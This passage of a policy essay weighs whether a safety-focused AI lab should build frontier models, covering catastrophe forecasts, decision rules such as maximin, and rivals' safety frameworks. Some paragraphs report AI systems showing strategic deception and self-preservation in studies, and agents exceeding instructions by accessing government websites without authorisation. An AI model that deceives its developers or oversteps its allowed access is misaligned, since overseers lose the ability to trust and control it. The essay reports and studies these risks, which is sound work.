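- 65 per cent that some deployed systems will then seek power on a scale that does, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.

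Multiplying the figures gives about 13.5 per cent. Splitting the estimate into steps usefully shows where people disagree, but the errors in each step also multiply. Lowering every figure by 10 percentage points would give about 6 per cent, and raising every figure by 10 points would give about 25 per cent.

A good record on other questions might be a reason to trust someone's long-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters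 had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Accuracy also had no clear correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so the scores don't show whether to believe the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe or the other group's lower ones.

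For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. The participants who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar thinks this may be a reason to trust the lower figures, but she also offers another explanation. Superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know what their friends think.

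Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by then at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a 99 per cent chance and the second 90, so the evidence will favour the first by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

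### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue for the claim in their title, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that assessments of existential risk must be somewhat speculative, because concrete evidence may come too late. But governments have to set priorities, and they give little attention to some speculative risks, such as alien invasion. They think the danger is that a number makes speculation look like measurement. Their objection covers forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events, except in "purely physical" systems. That exception is reasonable, because astronomers can use observations of an asteroid's orbit to calculate its chance of hitting the Earth, but nobody has similar equations for companies, governments and future AI systems.

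Hickman (2024), who then worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied on the forecasters' side in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She thinks probabilities for such events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. One of her reasons is accountability, since published probabilities let others track who consistently predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to publish forecasts of AI progress, but the tournament's results suggest that a good record on those forecasts won't show whom to trust about catastrophe. Her other reason, that probabilities complement scenario planning, is harder to dismiss. Without numbers, two officials who both call a risk "serious" may not realise that one means 1 per cent and the other 50.

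Weak estimates also do not favour any particular policy, since they can no more show that the risk is negligible than that it is 10 per cent. A comment on the Knightian norms post argues that someone who distrusts their own model of AI has to fall back on a more general expectation, which may not be reassuring.

### A probability that depends on the choice

A lab could not decide what to do from the overall risk alone, even if it had a perfectly reliable figure, because the risk depends partly on the lab's own decision, as Amodei's objection to the picture of dice implies. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does little to help a decision maker judge whether a particular course of action would change that chance.

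An invented example shows how much an overall figure can hide. Suppose an outside forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a lab will choose Lead and a 20 per cent chance that it will choose Abstain. The forecaster's overall chance of catastrophe is an average over the two choices:

P(catastrophe) = 0.8 × P(catastrophe if Lead) + 0.2 × P(catastrophe if Abstain).

If the lab has an 80 per cent chance of choosing Lead, an average risk of 10 per cent could come from risks of 10.5 per cent under Lead and 8 per cent under Abstain, or from 9.5 per cent under Lead and 12 per cent under Abstain. The lab should choose Abstain in the first case and Lead in the second, but nobody could tell from the published figure which case applies. The 80 per cent doesn't help the lab decide either, because it is the probability of the choice the lab is still making.

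Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, which ask how a forecast changes under different strategies. The 2026 panel's scenarios go some way towards this. The panel's median forecast for 2100 is 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one lab's presence shifts 5 percentage points of probability from slow progress to rapid progress. If we treat the medians as one person's probabilities, the lab's acceleration adds 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 percentage points to the risk. To reduce the risk overall, its good influence would have to remove more than that.

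This calculation probably overstates how much of the danger comes from speed. A forecaster who imagines rapid progress is imagining more powerful AI by 2030, and perhaps also a world in which such AI was easy to build. Some of the 8 points may come from those conditions, which the lab did not cause. The panellists said that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, but they did not separate this effect from the others.

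Asking forecasters directly what would happen if a lab abstained creates a similar difficulty. They might assume that the lab stopped because it saw something frightening, and raise their estimate of the risk for that reason. Abstaining would then seem to increase the risk, even if it was only a sign of it. A good question would rule this out, for example by specifying that the lab stopped because its investors lost interest.

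### Whether every choice reveals a probability

On the Bayesian view, debating whether to use a probability is pointless because anyone who acts already has one. The statistician Leonard Savage developed this view, and the economist Milton Friedman shared it. They treated a probability as a degree of belief that a person's choices reveal. Someone who will pay at most 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if it rains acts as if the chance of rain were 30 per cent. By the same reasoning, if a lab accepts the invented table and its fixed figures for Easy and Hard, wants the highest expected value and chooses Lead, it acts as if the probability of Effort were above about 0.46.

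Bayesians also argue that people whose betting prices break the rules of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. If someone pays 60 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if it rains, and another 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it doesn't, they have spent 120 dollars to receive 100.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that Knightian uncertainty is real, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) builds on his work. Sunstein accepts that choices imply probabilities, but points out that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, which doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. If someone infers a probability from a person's behaviour, it doesn't follow that the person should act on it. Sunstein asks on what basis a Bayesian could choose between 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent for the chance of horrific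 harm from AI in the next 50 years, and does not expect an answer.

His reply works well against a lab that wants to justify its strategy. If we infer from the lab's choice that it puts Effort above 0.46, we can't then use 0.46 as a reason for the choice. The lab still has to say what evidence supports the number.

The argument from sure loss does not require the probability to be a single number either. The second urn has an unknown mix of red and black balls, so a cautious player might buy a ticket on either colour for up to 40 dollars, sell one for 60 or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Nobody can trap this player into a certain loss. The two prices correspond to a range of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. A Bayesian can fairly object that a lab cannot refuse the trade, because it must either build or not build. But this shows only that someone with a range needs a further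 rule for deciding, and several such rules exist.

Sunstein also concedes that complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often say that a probability lies between two limits. A Bayesian would go further and assign probabilities to the figures within those limits. If 1 per cent and 19 per cent seem equally likely, the average is 10 per cent, and for a single immediate decision that average may be all that matters. But a lab with this uncertainty has much more to gain from research than one with good evidence for exactly 10 per cent, because the research might show whether the true figure is 1 or 19. If the lab reports only the average, it hides this reason to find out more before committing.

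### Events that nobody has imagined

Carpenter and colleagues doubt an assumption made so far, that people can at least list what might go wrong. Doctors who worry that a new drug might damage the liver know what liver damage looks like, and only have to find out how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, some harms have never occurred and nobody has thought of them. An analyst can't give a probability to an event that is missing from the list, so this is worse than Knightian uncertainty.

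Carpenter and colleagues propose a process that combines storytelling with insurance. They borrow the idea from a United States government programme that required insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a named corner in Atlanta, down to the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. For AI, one group would write a similarly detailed account of a catastrophe. Separate underwriters would then estimate its probability and the losses it would cause, and decision makers would combine the results before the process began again. Each round describes some events that no one had imagined before, so people can at least argue about their odds.

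A simple model of catastrophe risk adds up the losses from each catastrophe in a period. The expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from each. In a hypothetical case where underwriters expected one event every 50 years with an average loss of 200 billion dollars, the expected loss would be 4 billion dollars a year. The method suits disasters that can be counted and that an economy can survive. It fits human extinction badly, because there is no sensible figure for the loss and extinction can't happen repeatedly to give an average.

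The stories may be more useful than the overall forecasts for judging a lab's strategy. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include the earlier actions that could have prevented the catastrophe. Underwriters could price a story with a particular lab at the frontier and again without it. The difference would estimate how the lab's presence changes the risk, which an overall forecast doesn't show.

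Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the process has limits. Suppose the writers produced 20 scenarios, no two of which could both happen, and the underwriters gave each a probability of 0.1 per cent. The total would be 2 per cent, but it would leave out any scenario the writers had not thought of. Even if every estimate were right, the whole risk would be at least 2 per cent, and nobody would know how much higher it was.

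### What recent evidence narrows

Experiments on existing models can show whether some of the imagined dangers are realistic. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025. It looks for eight properties that could help a system escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. It rates each study on whether the test measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

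They judge loss of control "weakly plausible", and stress that this describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They had seven assessments of strategic deception, more than of any other property, and several independent demonstrations of it. But a model that deceives people under artificial instructions may be pursuing a goal or repeating a pattern from its training, and the tests could not always distinguish the two. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world.

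Better experiments may not close that last gap. For the most dangerous abilities, a fully realistic test might be too dangerous to run, so evidence could stay weak even if models had those abilities. Models have also advanced since mid-2025. These findings make it unreasonable to treat the risk as practically zero, but they are compatible with figures as far apart as 1 and 50 per cent.

Real incidents can supply some of the realism that experiments lack. The 2026 agent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is a reason beyond theoretical arguments to take risks from AI agents seriously. But one incident isn't enough to estimate a rate. An investigator would also need to know how many comparable agents had run without trouble and how many similar incidents had gone unnoticed. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from that rate would take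 a further argument about whether people could still correct a much more capable system.

In the worked example, this kind of evidence is mainly useful for judging whether the world is Easy. If models deceive their developers in realistic settings, ordinary safety methods are probably not enough. But testing one model's behaviour is little help in distinguishing Effort from Time, because it can't show whether rivals copy a careful lab or race against it.

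### One probability, a range or none

Someone judging the build-to-steer strategy could still settle on one probability. But in the worked example, Lead is the better choice if the probability of Effort is 0.5, and Follow is better if it is 0.4. They would therefore have to explain why the evidence supports one figure and rules out the other. The forecasts of catastrophe are far less precise than that, and they are about a different question.

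Someone who judges the strategy without probabilities avoids false precision, and can still discard dominated options and compare worst cases or regrets. But this approach treats an almost certain scenario the same as a barely possible one, and ignores whatever the judge knows about how labs, customers and governments behave.

Giving a range keeps that knowledge without claiming more, and it is the most defensible choice here, but it may not be enough to decide between the options. If the judge can defend only a range of 0.2 to 0.6 for Effort, again using invented figures, each of the three options has the highest expected value somewhere in that range. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 0.35 and 0.45, Follow would have the highest expected value throughout, and nobody would need to agree on a single figure or on the overall chance of catastrophe. That evidence would have to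 come from how rivals have responded to careful labs so far.

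## What the record shows about a careful lab's effect on its rivals

Anthropic is the obvious lab to study because its founders left OpenAI to start a company that would put safety first, and they hoped rivals would copy its practices. In the worked example, such a lab is in Effort if its rivals mainly adopt its methods, and in Time if they mainly speed up because of it.

Nobody can observe what the years since 2021 would have been like without Anthropic. A rival that adopts a practice after Anthropic does may have copied it, or both companies may have responded to the same law, incident or government request. Similarly, a rival that releases a model soon after Anthropic does may have already planned that date. The order of events by itself is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence. The evidence is stronger when the people involved gave their reasons at the time, or when no other cause seems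 likely.

### Safety frameworks and new laws

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to add stricter safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging this, and points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

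Responsible scaling policies are the clearest case of rivals following a careful lab, but the rivals had another reason to act. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies to set out their policies on responsible scaling. Anthropic may deserve some credit for that request too, because its policy staff had been promoting such policies to British and American officials.

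Anthropic may not have needed to build frontier models to have this effect. A research group without any models could have drafted the policy and taken it to the same officials. But it could not have shown that a company can adopt such a policy and still attract customers, and rivals may have found that more persuasive than a proposal. In the worked example, only this extra persuasion counts in favour of Lead or Follow over Abstain.

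California, New York and the European Union have since required frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund think the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these rules, while Anthropic says more cautiously that the principles behind those frameworks helped inform the rules. This may be Anthropic's most important effect, because laws can reach companies that would never have copied it by choice. The laws also make later frameworks harder to interpret, because developers now have to meet the requirements regardless of Anthropic's example. OpenAI (2026), for instance, said its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, was meant to explain how its practices fit the legal requirements in California and the EU.

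Anthropic has also resisted some regulation. In 2024 it declined to support an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, without substantial changes. The bill would have let the state sue developers for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred, and Anthropic wanted less of such enforcement. It gave the amended bill qualified support, but the governor vetoed it. Critics conclude that Anthropic used its influence to weaken the rules. That is partly fair, but the original bill probably had little chance of becoming law, since the governor rejected even the weaker version.

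### Safeguards and recruitment

Anthropic developed classifiers to meet the standards in its own policy. These programs check users' requests and a model's answers, and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated this level of protection in May 2025. It says some other companies have introduced similar classifiers, but does not name them.

This is closer to what Effort requires, because a working safeguard reduces a danger directly. Rivals had their own reasons to block such material, including the lawsuits and public anger that would follow an attack. Anthropic's example probably mattered most by showing that the safeguards were affordable. But these classifiers target people who misuse AI and would do little to stop an AI system from acting against its developers.

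Amodei also says that recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, but this evidence is harder to check. Such feedback could plausibly influence rivals, because good researchers are scarce and a practice that attracts them has commercial value. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. But he says only that rivals become more interested in a practice, not that they adopt it, and he doesn't name the practices or the rivals. The pressure should also work best for practices that cost little money to copy. A company might publish more safety research to win back recruits, but it is less likely to delay a profitable model to do so.

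Recruitment could also make rivals less careful. If Anthropic hires the people who worry most about safety, fewer of them remain at other labs to argue for caution.

### When a careful lab lowers its standards

Rivals can copy a loosened safety commitment as easily as a strengthened one. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened a clause that let it relax its safeguards if another developer was reaching the same capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Six months later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had added a similar clause to its own framework, saying it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If timing is enough to credit Anthropic with its rivals' frameworks, it is also enough to blame Anthropic for OpenAI's clause. In both cases, though, the companies may simply have faced the same problem.

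When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other labs would follow. In July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and that some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the findings to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable alternative.

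Over the same period, four of those companies and Elon Musk's xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines for doing so approached. The companies promised less where no law was about to require a commitment. This suggests that legislation preserves a practice better than a rival's example does.

Anthropic's revised policy does include one promise that could raise standards. If a rival has more effective safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise. If those companies did, an improvement at any lab could spread, whether or not the most careful lab was in front.

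### The charge of acceleration

The case that Anthropic's founders sped up the field starts with their work at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed. Amodei and several other future founders worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book about OpenAI that Amodei wanted to scale up the models as fast as possible but delay their release, which would give OpenAI a longer lead. He wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand chips at a time when a few dozen counted as a lot. Some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach. In January 2020, Amodei and other future founders also published "scaling laws", which competitors could use too. These laws describe how a model's performance improves with its size, training data and computing power.

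The lead did not last. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of it. Leaders at Google and Meta resisted their own researchers' requests to do the same until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Hao concludes that before then no other company or investor, even in Silicon Valley, was willing to put such large sums into scaling. If she is right, no one else in 2019 was going to build the technology as soon as OpenAI did.

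This is the best evidence for Time, but it is about OpenAI, which was then the lab that claimed it had to be at the frontier to make AI safe. The field also had very few serious competitors at the time. After ChatGPT showed that the technology could attract a huge number of users, many large companies were willing to fund it, and removing any one of them would probably have made less difference. Anthropic's future founders had left OpenAI well before it released ChatGPT.

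Anthropic held back its first Claude model in 2022, and ChatGPT set off the AI boom several months later. If Anthropic had released Claude at once, the boom might have started up to half a year earlier. One lab's restraint may therefore have delayed the boom, but only by months, because another lab was close behind.

Since then Anthropic has competed openly on capabilities. TechCrunch reported in 2023 that the company had told investors it would need a billion dollars over 18 months to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. That year Anthropic also introduced a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times ChatGPT's limit. In 2024 it released an early agent that could operate a computer. All this gave rivals something to beat, but critics would need evidence such as internal plans that brought a launch forward to show that rivals hurried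 as a result, and little of that is public.

More recent events are just as hard to interpret. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system showed an unprecedented ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in software, according to the Future of Life Institute. By August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have a critical level of cyberattack ability. Labs with similar methods and computing power would reach similar abilities at about the same time even if they ignored one another, so the timing alone doesn't show that the two labs were racing.

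Investment and recruitment speed up the field only if they add to its total resources. Amazon has invested 8 billion dollars in Anthropic, but it might otherwise have backed another developer. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has recommended jobs at Anthropic to people who worry about AI. Some of them would otherwise have joined a less careful lab, which supports the build-to-steer strategy. Others would have stayed out of the industry, so their work adds to the acceleration that critics complain about. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people are in each group.

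People inside the labs confirm that competition makes it harder to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees who asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their statement is credible because it does not flatter their employers. It implies that a strong competitor adds to the pressure on everyone else, but they did not estimate how much any one lab adds.

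Amodei answers the charge by saying that the net effect is still good, but others have defended the faster progress itself. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and later became an Anthropic trustee, has warned of a "hardware overhang". Chips keep getting better even when AI development is slow, so developers who started scaling later could have done so much more suddenly. On this view, early progress made later progress more gradual. Christiano guessed that this did more good than all the extra safety work people would have done if AI had advanced more slowly.

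Critics reply that the early rush also increased the supply of chips, because Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI and Nvidia expanded production to meet demand. The size of each effect is unknown. The overhang argument is mainly a reason to speed up while AI systems are still weak, so it is a poor defence of acceleration in 2026, when Amodei himself wants capabilities to advance more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up.

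### Whether rivals have become more careful

If the race to the top works, rivals' safety practices should improve and the gap between them and Anthropic should narrow. The Future of Life Institute has graded companies' practices since 2024. The first grades below come from an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
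|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved towards Anthropic in the first year or so, as the race to the top predicts. After that, only Meta improved, and four of the other companies got worse. In Effort, the lab's methods are supposed to reduce the risk everywhere, but they have not spread that far. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public policy on existential risk from DeepSeek or Alibaba, and by the following summer neither had published a safety framework. Even the leaders scored no higher than a D+ for existential safety in 2026.

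The institute has added companies and indicators over the years, so small changes in grades may mean little. Its reviewers rely mainly on public documents and companies' own answers, which they cannot independently verify. This may favour companies that publish a lot, as Anthropic does. The index also doesn't measure how much a company speeds up its rivals, so Anthropic could come first in either Effort or Time.

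OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of care, because the company gave up a product. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October release after safety tests. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company had just disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

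OpenAI began to slow down before Amodei called for the industry to do so, and the reasons it gave were about its own models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in part of its training and reports that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability. TechSpot pointed to another possible cause, Senator Bernie Sanders's threat just over a week earlier of Senate action against companies that did not slow down.

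Anthropic may still have had an indirect influence. OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra's hacking ability against a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, one of the frameworks that followed Anthropic's in 2023. A written threshold may have made it easier for employees to argue for a pause. But OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach beyond that framework, and it shelved Astra because of deception and unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's silence about Anthropic does not rule out an influence, since companies have little reason to credit competitors in public, but it does mean that nobody can count the decision as a success for the race to the top.

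Amodei's essay may have had more effect on what rivals said. Karpf notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk responded favourably. The same month, OpenAI announced that it would work with other frontier labs on shared standards, with or without government support. These are statements of intent, and it is too early to know how much the companies will change.

### Who supplies the estimates

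Much of the evidence that Anthropic has been a good influence on its rivals comes from Anthropic itself. The company has a stake in that conclusion, which it can use to justify raising more money and building more powerful models. If it concluded the opposite, it would lose its main reason for being at the frontier.

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He writes that by September 2026, Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. In Karpf's view, Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also argues that Amodei's regulatory proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make competitors adopt testing and auditing that it already does. He doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, since they would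 work beside much better paid employees and might eventually apply for the same jobs.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that make rivals adopt its practices, but that does not show that Amodei is wrong. If the practices are good, such rules will help everyone else as well as Anthropic, so outsiders have to judge whether the practices are good.

In Anthropic's defence, Amodei says that it has often given up revenue, or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", for the sake of its mission. The Future of Life Institute describes one case in which Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, although the institute's reviewers criticised the company's other military work. Such a sacrifice is good evidence that a company is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it has correctly judged its effect on others. If another developer accepted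 the terms Anthropic refused, Anthropic kept to its principles without changing how the military uses AI.

A judge can discount a company's testimony by asking how likely the company would be to give it in each world. A chief executive would probably say that his strategy was working in both Effort and Time. Suppose the chance of his saying so is 95 per cent in Effort and 85 per cent in Time, both invented figures. In the worked example, the two worlds have a combined probability of 0.7. If each starts at 0.35, hearing the statement raises *p*, the probability of Effort, to 0.7 × 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85), or about 0.37. Follow has the highest expected value both before and after this change.

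In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its capability thresholds had done little to create agreement about the risks, an admission that deserves more weight because it weakens the company's own case. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. One of Anthropic's reasons for working on large models was to produce compelling evidence about the risks, and its work at the frontier had not yet done so.

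Anthropic could make its claim about hiring much easier to check. It could publish a list of the practices that recruits mentioned, the companies they turned down and what those companies did afterwards, including cases where nothing changed. Better still, it could predict which practices rivals would adopt and by when.

Critics' testimony should also be given less weight. Someone who has argued for years that Anthropic betrayed its purpose is likely to conclude that an ambiguous product launch sped up rivals, whether or not it did.

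### How far the record moves the probability

Rivals have adopted frameworks and perhaps some safeguards, so someone who thought Effort almost impossible should raise *p*. Someone who thought it almost certain should lower *p*, because careful labs have probably affected the timetable, at least when few companies were scaling up, and their methods have not spread everywhere. The record does not justify a particular figure between those extremes, or show whether *p* is above or below either break-even point. It also cannot show whether safety research will take longer than the race allows, which is the other half of the definition of Time.

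The evidence is more useful for judging the invented scores for Follow. Anthropic's best-documented influence on its rivals came from the framework it published in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest public model. The best-documented acceleration came from GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released when it was in the lead. Both cases fit the table's assumption that a lab that falls behind loses its influence more slowly than its power to do harm. But these are only two cases, and Amodei believes a lab can do more to improve its rivals' practices when it leads. To support competing for first place, he would need examples of practices that rivals adopted only because Anthropic was ahead.

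## Choosing by the worst case

The record doesn't show whether Effort or Time is more likely, so a lab might look for a rule that doesn't need that probability. The best-known one is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, calls it the most cautious strategy possible because it limits losses without regard for gains. A lab that follows it chooses as if each option were certain to have its worst outcome.

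### What maximin picks

In the invented table, all three options have their lowest score in Hard, the world where nobody can make AI safe in time. Lead scores 5 there, Follow 8 and Abstain 10, so Abstain is the maximin choice.

Abstain's advantage in Hard is debatable. Someone who thinks a frontier lab could raise a more credible alarm would swap the two scores, giving Lead 10 and Abstain 5, and Lead would then be the maximin choice.

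A third person might think that the lab's choice makes no difference in Hard and give every option an 8. The options then tie under maximin. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, broke such ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes. These are 30 for Lead and 45 for both Follow and Abstain, so Lead drops out and the other two tie again. Their third-worst scores are 62 for Follow and 60 for Abstain, so Follow wins.

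Three reasonable views of Hard therefore lead to three different choices. Under maximin, the 25-point gap between Lead and Abstain in Effort and the 30-point gap in Time matter only if there is a tie. A defender of maximin could fairly say that doubling a 5 per cent chance of survival is worth a lot, but raising a 45 per cent chance to 70 is worth a lot too.

Economists have long complained that maximin gives too much weight to remote disasters. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a New Yorker offered a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane that might crash, so maximin favours the tedious job, however unlikely a crash is.

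Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, answers such objections by pointing out that they assume known odds, whereas the case for maximin concerns decisions where nobody knows them. He grants that the objections regain some force when people can put limits on the odds. The lab can set such limits, since the evidence about its rivals at least makes the extreme values of *p* hard to defend.

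### Adding the best case

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less gloomy rule in 1951. It scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. If *a* is the weight on the best outcome, the score is

*a* × best + (1 − *a*) × worst.

Lead scores 98*a* + 5(1 − *a*), which equals 5 + 93*a*. Follow scores 8 + 89*a* and Abstain scores 10 + 85*a*. When *a* is 0, the rule is the same as maximin.

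| Option | *a* = 0.25 | *a* = 0.6 | *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 28.3 | 60.8 | 88.7 |
| Follow | 30.3 | 61.4 | 88.1 |
| Abstain | 31.3 | 61.0 | 86.5 |

Abstain is best when *a* is below 0.5, Follow between 0.5 and 0.75, and Lead above 0.75. If Lead and Abstain swap their scores in Hard, Lead is best at every value of *a*, because it then has both the highest best score and the highest worst score.

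The number *a* measures how optimistic the decision maker is. Research into how labs behave can't show what its value should be, because it isn't a fact about AI. Two labs with the same evidence but different levels of optimism could both follow the rule correctly and still choose differently.

A bigger problem is that every best score in the table comes from Easy and every worst score comes from Hard. The rule therefore chooses between Lead and Abstain using only the two worlds where the lab's choice matters least, and leaves out the two that people argue about.

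Other rules that look only at the best and worst cases would do the same, and Hurwicz found that a few harmless-looking assumptions lead to such rules. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof with four assumptions:

- Preferences are consistent, so that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
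- An option that does better in every world is better.
- It doesn't matter which world produces which score.
- Merging two worlds makes no difference if each option scores the same in both.

Anyone who accepts all four assumptions must treat two options as equally good if they have the same best and worst scores. The assumption to question is that it doesn't matter which world produces which score. *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977) describes complete ignorance, in which a decision maker has no information that sets one world apart from another, but a lab that has watched its rivals for several years has some.

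Maximin and Hurwicz's rule can also fail to reject an option that is plainly worse. Competing for the front while keeping safety methods secret scores lower than Lead in the Effort scenario and no higher in any other. But the two options have the same best and worst scores, so both rules rank them equally unless the lab discards dominated options first.

Giving every world the same probability avoids that mistake too, but then the answer can change when someone splits the Time world in two. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because copying a column never changes the lowest score in a row. Gustafsson (2022) proves in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that no rule can avoid both faults while meeting some other plausible conditions.

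In his proof, one option scores 2 and 1 in two worlds, and another scores 1 and 2. If nothing distinguishes the worlds, the options are equally good. Splitting the second world in two changes the scores to 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 2. If splitting makes no difference, the options are still equally good. A third option scores 2, 2, 1. These are the same scores as 1, 2, 2 in a different order, so those two options are equally good. Therefore 2, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 1 are also equally good. But 2, 2, 1 is better in the middle world and no worse in the others.

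### The precautionary principle and its conditions

Environmental law contains a more familiar kind of worst-case reasoning, the precautionary principle. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. Under the weak version, scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to avoid precautions. Under the strong version, anyone who cannot rule out a serious harm must take serious measures to prevent it. A lab could accept the weak version and still choose any of the three options. The strong version would forbid many ordinary activities, so some philosophers have tried to specify when it applies.

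Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) includes a case where maximin is clearly sensible. Option A will bring either 100 dollars or a gunshot wound. Option B will bring either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, almost anyone would choose B. Gardiner built his principle on conditions that Rawls had set out for maximin, and added one of his own. Rawls had in mind people who must agree on the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. The conditions are:

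- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision maker cares little for any gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the decision maker could hardly accept.
- The threats are realistic (Gardiner's addition).

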